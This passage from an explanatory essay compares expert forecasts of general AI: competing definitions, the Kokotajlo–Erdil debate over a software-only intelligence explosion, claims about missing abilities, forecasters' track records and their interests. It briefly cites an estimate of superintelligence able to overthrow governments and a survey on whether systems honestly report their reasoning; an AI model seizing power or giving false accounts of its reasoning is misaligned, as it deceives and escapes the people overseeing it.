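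Around the end of May, in a talk at Stanford, Hassabis said "2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus presents this as contradicting Hassabis's forecast from four months earlier, but both ranges include 2031, and Hassabis may have learned something in between about what his own laboratory could do. Still, the middle of the new range is three and a half years earlier. Marcus does not quote a definition from the Stanford talk, so Hassabis may also have had an easier milestone in mind.

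*A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and many others, takes a middle course by comparing AI with one well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The total makes models easy to compare, but it can mislead, because a system that scores 90% might come close to the adult's level in all ten abilities or might be unable to remember anything from the day before. The equal weights are also a choice, and they probably understate how much a lack of memory would reduce a worker's value to an employer.

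Much of the apparent disagreement about dates is therefore about what "general AI" means. Huang and Hassabis could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether general AI exists. But even people who have the same event in mind can predict dates decades apart.

### How quickly progress could accelerate

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil are useful to compare because they agree about much of the present. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind who used to work on forecasts at the research group Epoch AI. The podcast host Patel (2026) brought them together on 27 November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

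| | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years | Over 50% | 10–20% |
| Full automation | AI research: slightly more likely than not in 2027 | All work: median of 2040 |
| Expected in 2027 | Superintelligence | AI that can beat any game on the Steam store, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed |

Erdil attributes the difference mainly to the software-only singularity, the idea that AI systems could improve AI software quickly with a fixed stock of chips and no new data from the world, and that each improvement would make the next one faster. Whether this happens depends on how fast research gets harder. Suppose AI systems need six months to double the efficiency of AI software, and each doubling makes them work twice as fast. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes 6 × 1.5/2 =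 4.5 months and the third about 3.4. An endless series of such doublings would take only 24 months in total, so some limit in the hardware or the mathematics would soon have to stop it. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the intervals are 6, 9 and 13.5 months, and progress slows.

Nobody has measured this ratio for fully automated research, which does not exist yet. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence that the loop would last long enough to matter. Kokotajlo accepts that the outcome is uncertain but expects a large acceleration. He believes AI companies are close to automating the whole research process, and that 2028 or 2029 is possible if 2027 is wrong.

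The argument depends partly on whether AI research consists mostly of checkable tasks or judged ones. If it is mostly writing programs and measuring their performance, models can practise it as they practise mathematics. If it depends on choosing which projects deserve months of computing time, the poor results on judging research proposals suggest that progress will be slower. Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed whether AI research is verifiable, and answering that question seems more likely to settle the argument than comparing the two forecasters' overall probabilities.

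Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, holds a view closer to Kokotajlo's. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Patel as saying that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. Such a system would have to be far more capable than one that matches an office worker, so this estimate implies a higher chance of general AI in the ordinary sense over the same period.

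In an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu expected general AI in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion was implausible. They nevertheless predicted that the economy would eventually double every year or two. They drew a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, in which extra horsepower was only one of many changes that reinforced each other. On this view, even with very intelligent machines, full automation also requires factories, institutions and other inventions. Its date depends on the slowest of these, and brilliant results in mathematics do not bring it much closer.

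### Which abilities are missing

Some experts give late dates because they think current systems lack an essential ability. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks they lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that predicting text will not supply these. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company building systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what happens in the world. His position is therefore more about the method than the date. It resembles Mitchell's argument about understanding, and the progress of larger models counts against both.

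In *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (2020), the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat argued instead that AI systems solve problems people have already put into a suitable form. A chess program searches through moves, but a person decided that the problem consisted of squares, pieces and legal moves. General intelligence would also have to work out what the problem is. The results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the strongest version of this argument, since the player has to discover the goal of each game. But the designers made sure each game has a goal to find, which scientists and fact-checkers can't count on in their work.

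Marcus agrees with what Hassabis said at Davos and concludes that general AI will not arrive this decade. Hassabis distinguished solving a hard conjecture from thinking of one, and dismissed solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as evidence. On that view, the far more impressive mathematics results of autumn 2026 do not settle the matter either. The distinction is reasonable, but it needs a test agreed in advance, because otherwise a critic can always reclassify a success as the easier kind of creativity.

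Marcus has taken some steps towards such a test. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. One task is to write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases. This is easy to score because a lawyer can look up the cases, and it requires a system to notice when it has no source for what it writes.

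Patel is hard to place in a single camp of experts. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that the industry's own behaviour showed how far away a human-like learner was. Companies were paying others to build practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. A system that learned as people do would pick up such skills at work, without these environments. Less than a year later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that he expected superintelligence by 2030. He still held that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

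The two positions are compatible if AI researchers can supply the missing ability, as Kokotajlo expects. He grants that current systems need far more data than people do, but thinks this weakness and others will "melt away" once research accelerates. A list of current failures therefore supports a late date only if there is also a reason to think the missing abilities will be hard to build. LeCun has such a reason, because he believes the whole approach is wrong.

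There is less evidence about everyday work than about mathematics. Wiblin (2026), who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI. Attempts to measure it include simulated vending machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government forms. Wiblin calls these experiments odd, and we can't learn much about offices in general from a single café. But managing a café involves conflicting reports from people with their own interests, which tests with an answer key leave out.

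### How well the forecasters have done

Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about 39 specific tasks, and some of those predictions can now be checked. One task was to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human help. The averaged forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years, by about 2050. Three years after the survey, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. Because a human took part, the proof may not satisfy the exact wording, but OpenAI's results on hundreds of other open problems suggest that the wording explains only a small part of the error.

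If the chance of success is the same every year, a forecast with a median of 27 years implies a probability of 1 − 2^(−3/27), or about 7%, of success within three years. The researchers' forecast was therefore far off, but a careful forecaster can make a single miss of this size. Misses in related fields are harder to excuse. When the survey asked which occupations machines would take over last, the most common type of answer was computer and mathematical work, where AI has since advanced fastest.

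The more recent forecasts also lagged behind actual progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so more than four-fifths of the growth expected by December had occurred within three weeks.

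Forecasts that were wrong about software and mathematics are not necessarily wrong about general AI, which can arrive only once AI has gained the slowest of the abilities it needs. If robotics and messy office work are the obstacle, a forecaster could be far too pessimistic about when AI will prove theorems and still be right to expect general AI in 2050. However, the record of past forecasts does show that a late date is not more trustworthy just because it sounds cautious.

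Individual forecasters have done a little better, though their errors have gone in both directions. Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra set out their expectations in *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023. A later commenter judged that Kokotajlo had expected somewhat too much of 2024, and that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario. The commenter was not sure whether Kokotajlo had meant his scenario as the most likely outcome or as an unusually fast one, a common ambiguity in forecasts told as stories.

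Kokotajlo's forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that he and his *AI 2027* colleagues moved their dates later during 2025, and that in 2026 he and Eli Lifland moved theirs earlier. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again later that year. The group's model originally predicted a milestone called the Automated Coder, which a company reaches when it would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. By November, Kokotajlo was again giving 2027, the year named in the original scenario, as the most likely year for fully automated AI research.

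Erdil's forecasts have moved earlier. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for US economic growth above 5% a year is 2055 to 2060. In the later interview, he gave 2045 or after for general AI, and he now gives 2040 for full automation. Part of this shift is due to the different milestones, since an economy could take years to respond to a technology that already works.

Other forecasters followed a similar pattern. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier in 2025, but everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These forecasters read each other's work and respond to the same product releases, so, as with websites that copy from one another, a dozen revised dates may contain little more information than two or three.

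### Who gains from an early date

Huang's company sells the chips on which most large models run, and Brockman's sells the model that he thinks may have been the first general AI. Both benefit if customers and investors believe that general AI has arrived. Anthropic's staff work for a company whose value, as TecnoAndroid notes, depends heavily on what people expect of future models, so the 91% figure partly reflects the company's culture. These interests don't make the statements false, and these people see more of the technology than almost anyone else, so a reader has to weigh their competence against their interests.

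Experts' interests do not always favour the same answer. Hassabis also runs a laboratory that would profit from excitement, yet at Davos he denied that the industry had already passed general AI and said that the term should not become a marketing tool. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company will do better if language models turn out to be a dead end, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising them. Ben Goertzel, who leads the AGI Society, told Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that he expects general AI in 2029, and he runs projects aimed at building it with different methods from those of the large companies. His forecast and projects are reasons for caution about his society's comparison, although its main complaint, that Huang and Brockman offered no definition, is easy to confirm.

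The most informative statements are those where the speaker would lose something by being wrong, or those that go against the speaker's interest. Erdil predicted that AI will be able to beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027, which anyone will be able to check. Huang's claim that "AGI has arrived" can't be proved wrong, because he never said what that would mean.

### What a date for general AI says about judging truth

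None of these surveys gives a date for AI that can judge the truth of the data it learns from, though some of the questions came close. One of the 39 tasks in the survey by Grace and colleagues was to give good answers to factual questions that have no definite correct answer, such as whether the thylacine, an Australian predator last seen in the 1930s, is extinct. A good answer requires judging evidence, in this case weighing doubtful sightings against decades without a confirmed one. This task was not among the six that the surveyed researchers expected to take more than ten years, so they put it at around 2033 or sooner, well before their date for general AI. They seem not to have shared the view that only a general AI could do such work.

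In the same survey, only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not that users of AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. That question concerns honesty about the system's own reasoning, and a system could judge websites well and still give a false account of how it did so. Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that researchers would soon solve the problem of factual accuracy in AI systems. But accuracy can come from well-chosen data or a good search engine as well as from the system's own judgement.

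The definition of general AI determines how much a forecast date implies about this ability. To meet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, a system would have to outperform most professional fact-checkers, historians and medical reviewers, because their jobs are non-physical. Its arrival would be strong evidence that AI could judge a text it was given at least as well as a good specialist, though the definition lets it fail a tenth of tasks. It would be much weaker evidence about what happens during training, because the definition measures the work of a finished system. That system might have absorbed thousands of falsehoods and corrected them only when it looked something up.

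A late date for general AI doesn't mean that the ability to judge sources will also come late. General AI needs many abilities, and the last to arrive determines the date. Suppose it needs ten that develop independently. A forecaster who gives each a 93% chance of existing by 2050 should then give all ten a chance of 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. Real abilities tend to develop together, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but AI could still learn to judge sources many years before general AI arrives if robots or lasting memory were the obstacle.

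If Huang and Brockman are right instead, general AI already exists and often guesses when it does not know, as Astra's hallucination rate shows. General AI can therefore arrive without reliable judgement if the definition is loose enough to include such a model. A definition strict enough to guarantee that judgement puts the date later, but mostly because of its other requirements.
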